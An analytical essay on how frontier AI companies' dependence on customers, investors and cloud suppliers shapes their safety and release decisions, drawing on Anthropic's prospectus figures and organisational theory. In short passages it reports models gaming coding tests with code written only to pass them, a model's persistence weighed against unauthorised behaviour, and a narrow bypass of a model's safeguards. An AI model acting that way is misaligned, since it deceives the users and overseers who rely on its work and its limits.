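# How commercial dependence on customers and early adopters shapes the governance of frontier AI companies

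## What does it mean for a frontier AI company to depend on its customers?

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known, and China has several more. Training and running these models costs billions of dollars a year. The companies get most of what they need from chatbot users, businesses that pay for access, governments, investors, and cloud providers that rent out computing capacity, all of which are free to stop supplying it. Relying on them in this way is called commercial dependence. It matters for governance because the companies decide, largely on their own authority, when a model is safe enough to train further or sell, and an urgent need for sales may affect that decision.

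On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a decision of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend. No security incident had forced the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

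Customers notice a pretraining delay only when the finished model arrives late. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, which affected customers sooner by pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly", though the article treats the two decisions as one and reports the six-week pretraining delay as a release delay. In the essay itself, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, which is a chief executive's account of his own company's record.

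The pause may have involved little commercial sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though shareholders might have objected because the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors punish every delay. The gain in safety may also have been small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

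OpenAI had faced a similar choice in September, with a launch planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Businesses that give long tasks to an AI system are paying largely for persistence, so the property that made the model attractive to customers was nearly the same one that made it hazardous. NPR describes the launch as delayed and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, describes it as cancelled, but in both accounts OpenAI did not have the new model to sell in October.

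### How the companies earn money

Individuals pay a flat monthly subscription for a better version of a chatbot that many others use free. Software developers pay to send requests to the model from their own programs, usually under consumption-based pricing, which charges for each token (a fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes. Large organisations negotiate enterprise contracts, which add security terms and support and often also charge by the token. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell models to their own customers, so an AI company's model may reach businesses the company has never dealt with directly. Advertising earns revenue from people who use the chatbot free, which gives the company a reason to care how long they spend on it.

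Frontier AI companies differ a good deal in how much they depend on customers for their AI models. Google and Meta earn most of their income from advertising on older products, and they would keep that income even if they lost AI customers. Anthropic has no comparable income from older products. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses paying by consumption supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. (The S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before first selling shares to the public.) Many of these customers can cut their use or end the contract with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments.

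Metered pricing lets customers act on dissatisfaction sooner. A dissatisfied business can send half its requests to a rival the same day without cancelling anything, whereas a dissatisfied subscriber who leaves costs the company one fee at the end of the month.

### Resource dependence theory

The standard account of organisational dependence is Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). It starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs. Whoever controls what an organisation lacks has power over it, and A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. The book's two case studies, one of Israeli managers and one of American defence contractors, both concern government control.

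Three tests settle how strong a dependence is:

- **Importance.** This has two parts, the share of the organisation's inputs or sales that the exchange accounts for, and whether the organisation could keep going without it. The two can come apart. An office spends little on electricity and cannot work without it.
- **Discretion.** How freely can the other side decide who gets the resource and on what terms? A supplier of something vital has less power if a contract or a law obliges it to deliver.
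- **Alternatives.** Dependence is strongest when few others could supply the same thing.

When two organisations depend on each other, the less dependent one has power over the other, and if they are equally dependent, neither does. Pfeffer and Salancik also thought that an organisation is more likely to comply with a demand when the other side can see whether it has. This is awkward for AI safety because customers can see a late launch, a high price or a refused request, but have almost no way to see how well a developer guards its model weights. Their pressure will therefore tend to fall on the things they can observe.

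An organisation under pressure can comply or appear to comply. *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a university that adopts a generous student-aid scheme but does not advertise it. The notes also describe a more polite option, which is to tell one party that its request would violate the demands of another. An AI company could cite its published safety policy in the same way to refuse an impatient customer.

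The other responses try to change the dependence itself. A company can diversify, as Anthropic does by buying computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It can acquire its supplier or belong to it, as Google DeepMind belongs to a company that owns data centres. It can bind the other side by contract. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens in exchange for multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend. A company can also lobby, and Amodei's November essay asks for a law that would make every company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Whatever else such a law did, it would make it easier for Anthropic to wait, because its customers would have fewer faster rivals to go to.

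Growth is also supposed to help, because a large organisation has spare resources and can withstand a demand that would ruin a small one. This is less true of a company that has already promised its future income to its suppliers.

Six groups matter most to a frontier AI company. The entries below are rough judgements, made with Anthropic in mind.

| Group | Importance of what it supplies | Its discretion | The company's alternatives |
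|---|---|---|---|
| Mass users | Subscriptions and feedback; vital where a chatbot is the main business | High, but each user acts alone | Plenty for any one user, none for all of them |
| Business customers | Most of the revenue | High, unless they have signed a minimum spend | Other businesses, though the largest are hard to replace |
| Governments | Contracts, and legal permission to operate | High, within what courts allow | None at home |
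| Investors | Money for training and computing before sales cover it | High until they have paid in | Many, but few who can supply the largest sums |
| Cloud providers | Computing capacity, without which the service stops | Lower once a contract binds them | Very few |
| General public | Trust, votes and tolerance of data centres | Diffuse and slow | None |

The groups in the table are not separate, because a dispute with one customer can scare off others. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic has since warned investors that other customers might delay buying, decide against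 it or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a dissatisfied customer can leave (exit) or complain in the hope that the seller will change (voice). Exit is easy and directly reduces revenue, but a company whose sales fall has to guess why. Voice explains the problem but takes effort, and a seller may ignore it unless the customer could plausibly leave.

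Exit and voice can also work against each other. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained, had switched to lorries. Something similar could happen to an AI developer. If the customers who care most about safety leave first, those who remain will mostly ask for speed and lower prices.

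Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" relies on combining exit with voice. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. His claim about customers is much weaker, that the same "sometimes" happens with them, and the essay's example is about hiring. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had warned that commercial incentives could also spur a race to the bottom. Exit pushes a company towards whatever the people leaving wanted, which may not be caution.

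### Customers depend on the company too

Customers find it harder to switch developers than their contracts suggest. A business that builds on a model writes and tests instructions for it, connects the model to its own records, trains staff, and gets approval from its security and legal departments. Another developer's model will respond differently to the same instructions, so the business would have to redo much of this work. Its threat to leave therefore becomes less credible as it builds more on the model.

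Spending figures are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. PitchBook (2026), a financial-data firm, conservatively put Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that an existing group of customers was spending 40% more than a year before, even after subtracting those who had left or cut back. PitchBook contrasted this with consumer businesses, where people stay out of habit rather than under contract. The note came out in June, before the prospectus, and the contrast now looks too simple. If most business customers may leave at short notice, contracts don't explain why they stay. They may stay because switching is a nuisance, or because they like the product and want more of it, and a high retention figure is consistent with either explanation.

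Sometimes the developer has nearly all the discretion over who can use a model. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a handful of organisations, a practice known as restricted release. Its stated reason, in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is that people could misuse the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. A public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards may have been ready, or demand may have been hard to resist, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

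### What governance covers here

Governance means the arrangements that determine who in a company makes decisions, what rules they follow, and who can overrule them. The board of directors, at the top, appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before training or release continues. The company writes this policy itself and can usually change it. Release decisions include when to start a training run, when staff may use a new model internally, which customers get it first, when to launch it, and whether to withdraw it.

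Some of these companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than profit. Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The directors decide how much weight to give each. Customers complicate that decision because both delayed and unsafe models can hurt them.

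Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a blunter test of governance. They ask which named person can stop a training run or a release, rather than just recommend stopping it. They doubt that companies can answer well, partly because companies have already committed money to computing capacity as a bet on speed and, in their view, cannot slow down as a result. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's missed October launch are evidence against the strict version of that claim, since in both cases somebody did say no. But the paper also asks whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on, and a six-week delay is only a mild test of that.

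## How concentrated is the revenue, and what happens if a large customer leaves?

A company can more easily refuse a customer who supplies 1% of its revenue than one who supplies 12%. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had two customers of about 12% each in 2025. Together they supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue of about $4.6 billion, or roughly $550 million each.

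Revenue was less concentrated in the first nine months of 2026 than in 2025, when the two largest customers supplied 24% of it. In the 2026 period, no customer supplied more than 10%, so the two largest supplied at most 20% together. The five largest supplied about 25%, so the two largest supplied at least two-fifths of that, or about 10%.

The top five customers' share of revenue seems to have kept falling during 2026. According to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the analyst firm Sacra, customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving 21% for the top five. Since the top five's share over the nine months was near 25%, they must have supplied about 29% in the first half of the year, assuming they were much the same five customers.

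The top five customers greatly increased their spending, to around $8.3 billion in nine months, nearly twice what all of Anthropic's customers paid in 2025. Their share of revenue fell only because other customers' spending grew faster.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 of them brought in over $10 million each. By Sacra's figures, the 11,900 supplied 74% of revenue and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep drawing "a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers", and that some customers' share of revenue might rise.

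### Who the two customers may have been

Anthropic did not name its two largest customers of 2025. That August, VentureBeat, citing people familiar with the matter, identified them as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two AI coding tools. It reported that together they contributed about $1.2 billion of a $4 billion run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). But the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) writes in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* that the news site The Information had reported the two customers' share without confirming who they were, and that some investors had guessed the names. Nobody has confirmed the guess, but it is plausible because coding was Claude's strongest market and both tools offered Claude to their users.

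If the guess is right, both customers were well placed to leave. Each lets its users choose among several developers' models. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). SpaceX develops AI models that compete with Claude, and it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Cursor expects SpaceX's chips to let it build "stronger models that are also more economical to run" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). Such models would give Cursor an alternative to Claude that it would not need to get from another developer.

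Anthropic has so far not seen the rapid loss of customers that VentureBeat warned might follow in the week OpenAI launched GPT-5. Claude Opus 4 then cost about seven times as much per token as GPT-5 for some tasks. Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose from about $5 billion at the time to $9 billion by the end of 2025, and the two large customers each supplied 12% of revenue over the whole year. The price gap was evidently not enough to drive customers away while Claude remained good at coding.

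Spellbook, a smaller Anthropic customer that sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model budget to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

### What customers have promised to pay

Businesses paying by consumption provided roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, a share that barely changed over nine months. Consumption fees brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions $6.9 billion. Many of the largest customers can cut their spending at short notice, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which relays Reuters' account of a draft prospectus.

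A contract's length matters less here than whether it sets a minimum spend. A business may sign a three-year agreement that fixes the price per token but doesn't commit it to spending anything. If it then sends all its requests to another provider, Anthropic receives no revenue from it even though the agreement is still in force.

The multi-year contracts that Anthropic now offers close this gap. If a business promises to spend at least $10 million a year for three years in return for cheaper tokens, but uses only $6 million worth in the second year, it still owes $10 million for that year. In resource dependence theory's terms, the customer has given up some of its discretion. Such a contract should also reduce the revenue that Anthropic loses by delaying a release, because customers owe the minimum whichever model is on sale. But it protects only the minimum, so a customer that had been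 spending $30 million a year could still cut $20 million.

These contracts still cover only a small part of the business. Anthropic's remaining performance obligations, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned, rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Quarterly revenue grew faster over the same period, by 47%. At the third quarter's pace, $13.8 billion is about 11 weeks of revenue, and customers will pay some of it over several years.

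Customers have their own reasons to avoid long-term commitments. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Michael Levine, finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, as saying "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because another developer might overtake everyone with its next model.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has made much longer commitments to its suppliers of computing capacity. For example, if it spends less with Google than it agreed to, it must pay Google the difference.

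Press reports give very different totals for these commitments, partly because they count different things and partly because Anthropic kept signing new deals. The largest totals come from the amended prospectuses of November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes the last of these prospectuses.

| Published | Total | What it counts | Reported by |
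|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | At least $518 billion | Infrastructure spending over a decade with six partners, from a draft prospectus | Dina |
| 26 October 2026 | At least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing only | Kahn |
| 26 October 2026 | Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of computing chips | Kahn |
| 2 November 2026 | About $895 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones, leases that have not begun and deals signed after September | Rijo; Sacra |
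| 10 November 2026 | About $901 billion | The same categories, updated | EconoTimes |

Another figure, $637 billion, comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes it without explaining what it includes. The rise from $518 billion to $901 billion in six weeks therefore does not mean that Anthropic bought $383 billion of new capacity in that time. Some of the growth was real, though, since the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October and early November versions.

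The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than the total. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, compared with third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion when multiplied by four. The remaining commitments up to the end of 2030 average roughly $117 billion a year, well above the $80 billion run rate that Sacra estimates for the end of October. Anthropic could therefore keep every customer at today's spending and still be unable to cover the payments from revenue.

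This is why Anthropic warned investors that it must grow rapidly, though it added that it expected its rate of growth to decline.

At the end of September, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its November share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold alongside the company. Even without the new money, Anthropic could meet a year's compute payments from savings after a very bad year for sales, but it could not keep doing so for long.

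Dario Amodei defended the approach at a conference in December 2025. Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it cannot pay. Amodei said the company planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. That is prudent if the forecasts are sound, but outsiders cannot see them.

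Ordering too little was also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which cost much more than capacity it had booked years ahead. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed the short-term capacity and $2.0 billion of accounting charges for a donation-matching programme.

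### A worked example

The figures below are for a hypothetical company with annual revenue of 100. Serving customers costs 15, which varies with use. Committed compute costs 60, other fixed costs are 20, and profit is 5. Then either a customer that provides 12 of the revenue leaves, or a delayed release reduces revenue by 10.

| | At the start | A customer worth 12 leaves | A delayed release costs 10 |
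|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 88 | 90 |
| Cost of serving customers | 15 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Committed compute | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Other fixed costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit or loss | 5 | −5.2 | −3.5 |

For every 1 of revenue the company loses, it saves only 0.15 in serving costs, so profit falls by 0.85. Losing the customer worth 12 therefore cuts profit by 10.2. The company breaks even if it loses 5.9 of revenue and makes a loss beyond that, so a fairly modest safety decision could eliminate the year's profit.

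The serving cost in the example is realistic. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its revenue. But the example's other computing costs are higher than Anthropic's. Serving and committed compute together take 75% of revenue in the example, whereas all of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure came to 58% of revenue in the third quarter.

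A delay may also do less lasting harm than the table suggests, because customers who wait will start paying for the new model once it arrives. Whether they wait depends on what rivals do in the meantime. VentureBeat reports mixed survey findings from 2025. Businesses moved to the newest models within weeks of release, but 66% upgraded with their existing provider.

The example also assumes that the company cannot reduce its committed compute, which is too strict for Anthropic. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, carries termination rights or depends on conditions that haven't been met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice.

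Suppose the company in the example can cancel 24% of its compute, or 14.4. After losing the customer, it cuts its compute bill by 12%, from 60 to 52.8, which is half of what it could cancel, and makes a profit of 2.0 instead of a loss of 5.2. If it must give 90 days' notice, it pays the full rate for the first quarter, so compute costs 54.6 over the year and profit is 0.2. Most of the damage in the original example therefore came from assuming that compute was fixed.

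The same steps produce a profit of 1.0 for a delayed release. This is less useful in practice, because a company that expects to launch a model in a few months would be foolish to give back the computers needed to run it.

Losing a large customer also does less damage when a company is short of computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was renting expensive extra computers because it did not have enough. If a large customer had left then, Anthropic could have given the freed capacity to other customers or stopped renting the most expensive computers. Its revenue was also growing so fast that, at the quarter's average rate, about a month of growth would have replaced a customer worth 12% of revenue. The loss in the table better describes a company whose growth has slowed after it has paid for too many computers.

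A financial loss would not necessarily put an AI company out of business. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was about $8 billion, well above its revenue, and investors kept funding it. But they did so because they expected growth, and a company that turns customers away could give them reason to doubt that growth.

A company can also lose a lot of revenue by cutting off customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms, according to Fried. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, about as much as an average member of the top five paid. Some outside experts think much of it came from distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times to train another model on its answers. In the example, cutting off customers worth 6 would turn the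 profit of 5 into a loss of 0.1. Anthropic may since have cut off many of these customers, but a company in this position has a financial reason to be slow to find them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. *Meet the father of Claude*, a research note from the investment firm InterCapital, describes this as the inverse of OpenAI's consumer-dominated mix. The note gives no percentage for OpenAI, so "inverse" is better read as a rough contrast than as an exact 85% consumer share. There seem to be no public figures for OpenAI's largest customers to compare with Anthropic's.

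Individual subscribers pay too little to bargain with a developer. Anthropic's five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, as much as nine million people would have paid over that period for Claude's $20 monthly plan. A company that relies on such plans for its revenue can ignore any one complaint, and no single customer's departure would cost it 12% of revenue overnight, but it is exposed to changes that annoy millions of subscribers at the same time. OpenAI also sells to businesses, many of which use Anthropic's models too and move work between the two companies, so its business revenue is exposed to much the same risk as Anthropic's.

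Google DeepMind effectively has one source of funds, its parent company Alphabet, so its concentration is 100% by the usual measure. It is still the least exposed of the three companies to losing a customer, because Alphabet has advertising income. Google also trains and runs its Gemini models largely on its own chips in its own data centres, where it can use idle capacity for other products.

DeepMind is exposed to pressure from Alphabet's managers, who can push for a launch to protect Google's search engine or cloud business. Comparing companies' customer lists would not reveal this pressure. There seems to be no public account of how Alphabet sets DeepMind's budget or what it expects in return.

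### Why falling concentration need not mean falling dependence

Having many customers protects a company only if they leave for different reasons. Suppose a company has 100 customers, each of whom provides 1% of its revenue and has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the company loses 5% of its revenue on average, and it loses more than 10% only about once in 87 years. If they all respond to the same event, revenue is just as concentrated and the average loss is still 5%, but the company loses every customer one year in twenty.

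Anthropic's customers fall somewhere in between. They work in different industries and have different needs, but a rival's better model would be available to all of them on the same day. Sacra observes that companies shift work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model does a task best. A general effort to cut AI bills, like the one Axios described in June, would also involve many customers at once. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter, so most have little to gain from cutting that bill and could easily afford to pay a second developer as well.

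Competition led Anthropic to cut prices without any single buyer having to make a threat, and those cuts have already cost it more than losing one of its two largest 2025 customers would have. The company estimated that the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, before counting any extra use that lower prices attracted. Each of the two customers had paid about $550 million in all of 2025.

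Although Anthropic's customers are widely spread, nearly half of its sales go through a few cloud partners, some of which are also shareholders. These partners accounted for 47% of sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic's reliance on them did not fall even as it added thousands of customers.

Rapid growth makes customer departures hard to see from outside. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, far above PitchBook's cautious June estimate of 140%. This means existing customers as a group were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier. Several large customers could have left that year without changing the figure much, because higher spending by the others would have outweighed the loss.

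As revenue becomes less concentrated, each large customer has less leverage over the company. Anthropic can more easily refuse an exemption from a usage rule or early access to a model to a customer that supplies 5% of revenue than to one that supplies 12%. It has a much harder time refusing what nearly all customers want, such as a model at least as good as the competition's, delivered on time. A safety delay withholds that from all of them at once.

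## How do early adopters steer what gets built?

Customers disagree about what would make a model better. A programmer wants working code, for example, while a bank wants accurate spreadsheets. An AI company has limited staff and computing power, so it has to decide whose request comes first. Early adopters, the customers that build on a new model or product before most of the market, have an unusually large say because the company hears from them first. Two older theories, neither about AI, help explain this influence.

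### Powerful customers and lead users

Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, argue that a firm's existing customers largely decide which of its projects get money and staff. They apply resource dependence theory to what happens inside a firm. Engineers think of more products than the firm can pay for, and managers support the ones they can show will sell, most easily by pointing to a large customer who wants the product. A project without such a customer may never be rejected outright, but it loses people and money to other projects.

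The evidence comes from the disk drive industry. For *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen collected the specifications of every model that any company introduced between 1975 and 1994, and interviewed executives. He describes how Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, showed customers such as IBM a working 3.5-inch drive in early 1985. The customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes, but the smaller drive held 20 and cost more per megabyte. Seagate's programme manager lowered his sales estimates, and the executives cancelled the project.

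Another company, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers. One customer, Compaq, had put $30 million into starting Conner and supplied nearly all of its first-year revenue of $113 million. By the time Seagate shipped a 3.5-inch drive in 1988, the industry had sold almost $750 million worth of them.

Seagate's engineers had no trouble building the drive. Established firms also led the industry in far harder projects when their customers wanted the results, and IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on a single improved component. Still, one industry is a narrow base for a general theory. Danneels's *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* reopens several questions about the theory, including how far it can predict failures and what it implies about the merits of listening to customers.

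In *Lead Users*, Eric von Hippel (1986) describes customers of any size who have a strong need months or years before most of the market does. Since nobody sells what these lead users want, they often try to build it themselves, and a manufacturer can learn from their designs as well as their wishes. Urban and von Hippel (1986) tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards. They developed product concepts from what lead users told them and showed the concepts to a representative sample of users, who strongly preferred them. This is decent evidence that lead users anticipate what others will want, though people who say they prefer a concept may not pay for the product.

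In AI, a customer can quickly go from lead user to powerful customer. Cursor was a small start-up when it began building a code editor around language models. If the guess about Anthropic's two largest customers of 2025 is right, Cursor had become one of them within a few years.

### From complaint to training goal

Suppose a start-up builds a coding tool on a new model. The start-up chooses the tasks, so the model's developer sees how the model handles large, messy programs as well as exam questions. Programmers accept some of the model's edits and reject others, and the start-up tells the developer what went wrong. The developer turns the most common failures into training tasks and into benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models and companies cite in launch announcements. The next model improves most at coding, so more coding companies sign up, and their complaints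 have more influence on the next round of development.

The developer doesn't need to train on the start-up's own code for this to work. Anthropic and OpenAI have long said that they do not train on business customers' data by default. A clear description of a failure is often enough for the developer to write similar tasks of its own. (Companies also train models on ordinary users' ratings, which raises different problems.)

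Company statements from 2025 support several of these steps. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said it had focused somewhat less on math and computer science competition problems and more on the tasks businesses use models for. Programmers then complained that the model sometimes made a test pass by writing code that worked only for that test. In May, Anthropic reported that its new Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

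When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it similarly credited close work with developers for helping it improve the model on the tasks that mattered most to their applications. It reported that GPT-4.1 scored 60% higher than GPT-4o on the internal benchmark of Windsurf, a coding tool, so it was using a customer's own test to make the case for its model.

Revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, is consistent with the last step, in which a better model attracts more of the same customers. Anthropic opened the product to everyone in May 2025 and has reported that Claude Code's run rate passed $500 million by September 2025, $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Between the first and last of those reports, the company's total run rate rose from about $5 billion to $14 billion, so Claude Code's share grew from roughly 10% to 18%.

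### Do companies favour coding for their own reasons?

AI companies employ many programmers, and a model that writes good code helps them build the next model faster, so they might have favoured coding even if no customer had asked for it. Anthropic said in February 2025 that Claude Code was already indispensable to its own team, when outsiders could use it only as a limited preview. The product's first lead users, in von Hippel's sense, were Anthropic's own employees. OpenAI has been open about the same motive. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and as a full AI researcher by March 2028.

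Coding also suits the way companies train models. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, which gives the model clear feedback on millions of practice attempts. Legal advice and marketing plans are harder to grade at that scale.

Coding is a poor test of customers' influence, because customers and researchers both want it and training methods suit it. Anthropic's shift away from competition problems doesn't prove customers' influence either, since AI researchers also work in large, untidy programs. Skills that businesses want and AI researchers hardly need are better evidence. Anthropic's published results for Claude Fable 5.2 list two coding tests first and a test of business workflows third. The score on the workflow test rose from 31.4% for Fable 5.1 to 51.4%. But the largest gain in the same table was in simulated robotics, from 27.6% to 64.9%, and robot makers are not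 known to be large customers of Anthropic, so some skills seem to improve because the model as a whole does.

Customers probably influence the details of a coding model more than the decision to build one. If so, a company that lost its coding customers would have less money for such models but would still want them for its own staff.

### When the developer chooses the customer

A developer can also choose its early adopters. Anthropic did this for commercial reasons in June 2025, when the press was reporting that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given his company less than five days' notice before cutting off nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other providers and asked some users to connect their own Anthropic accounts.

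Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf, and Claude returned to the product. Nobody had accused Windsurf of misusing the model. Anthropic could use the same reasoning against Cursor now that SpaceX owns it, but SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic and could retaliate.

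Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws to its strength in coding and reasoning. Coding customers want a model that finds bugs so that they can fix them, but attackers can use the same skill to break into systems, so making the model better at programming also made it better at hacking.

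On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to release the model generally.

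The group grew in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A few days later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners.

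On 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Officials apparently feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

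Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that these were around 100 American organisations, so the foreign partners that had joined weeks earlier had to wait longer. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

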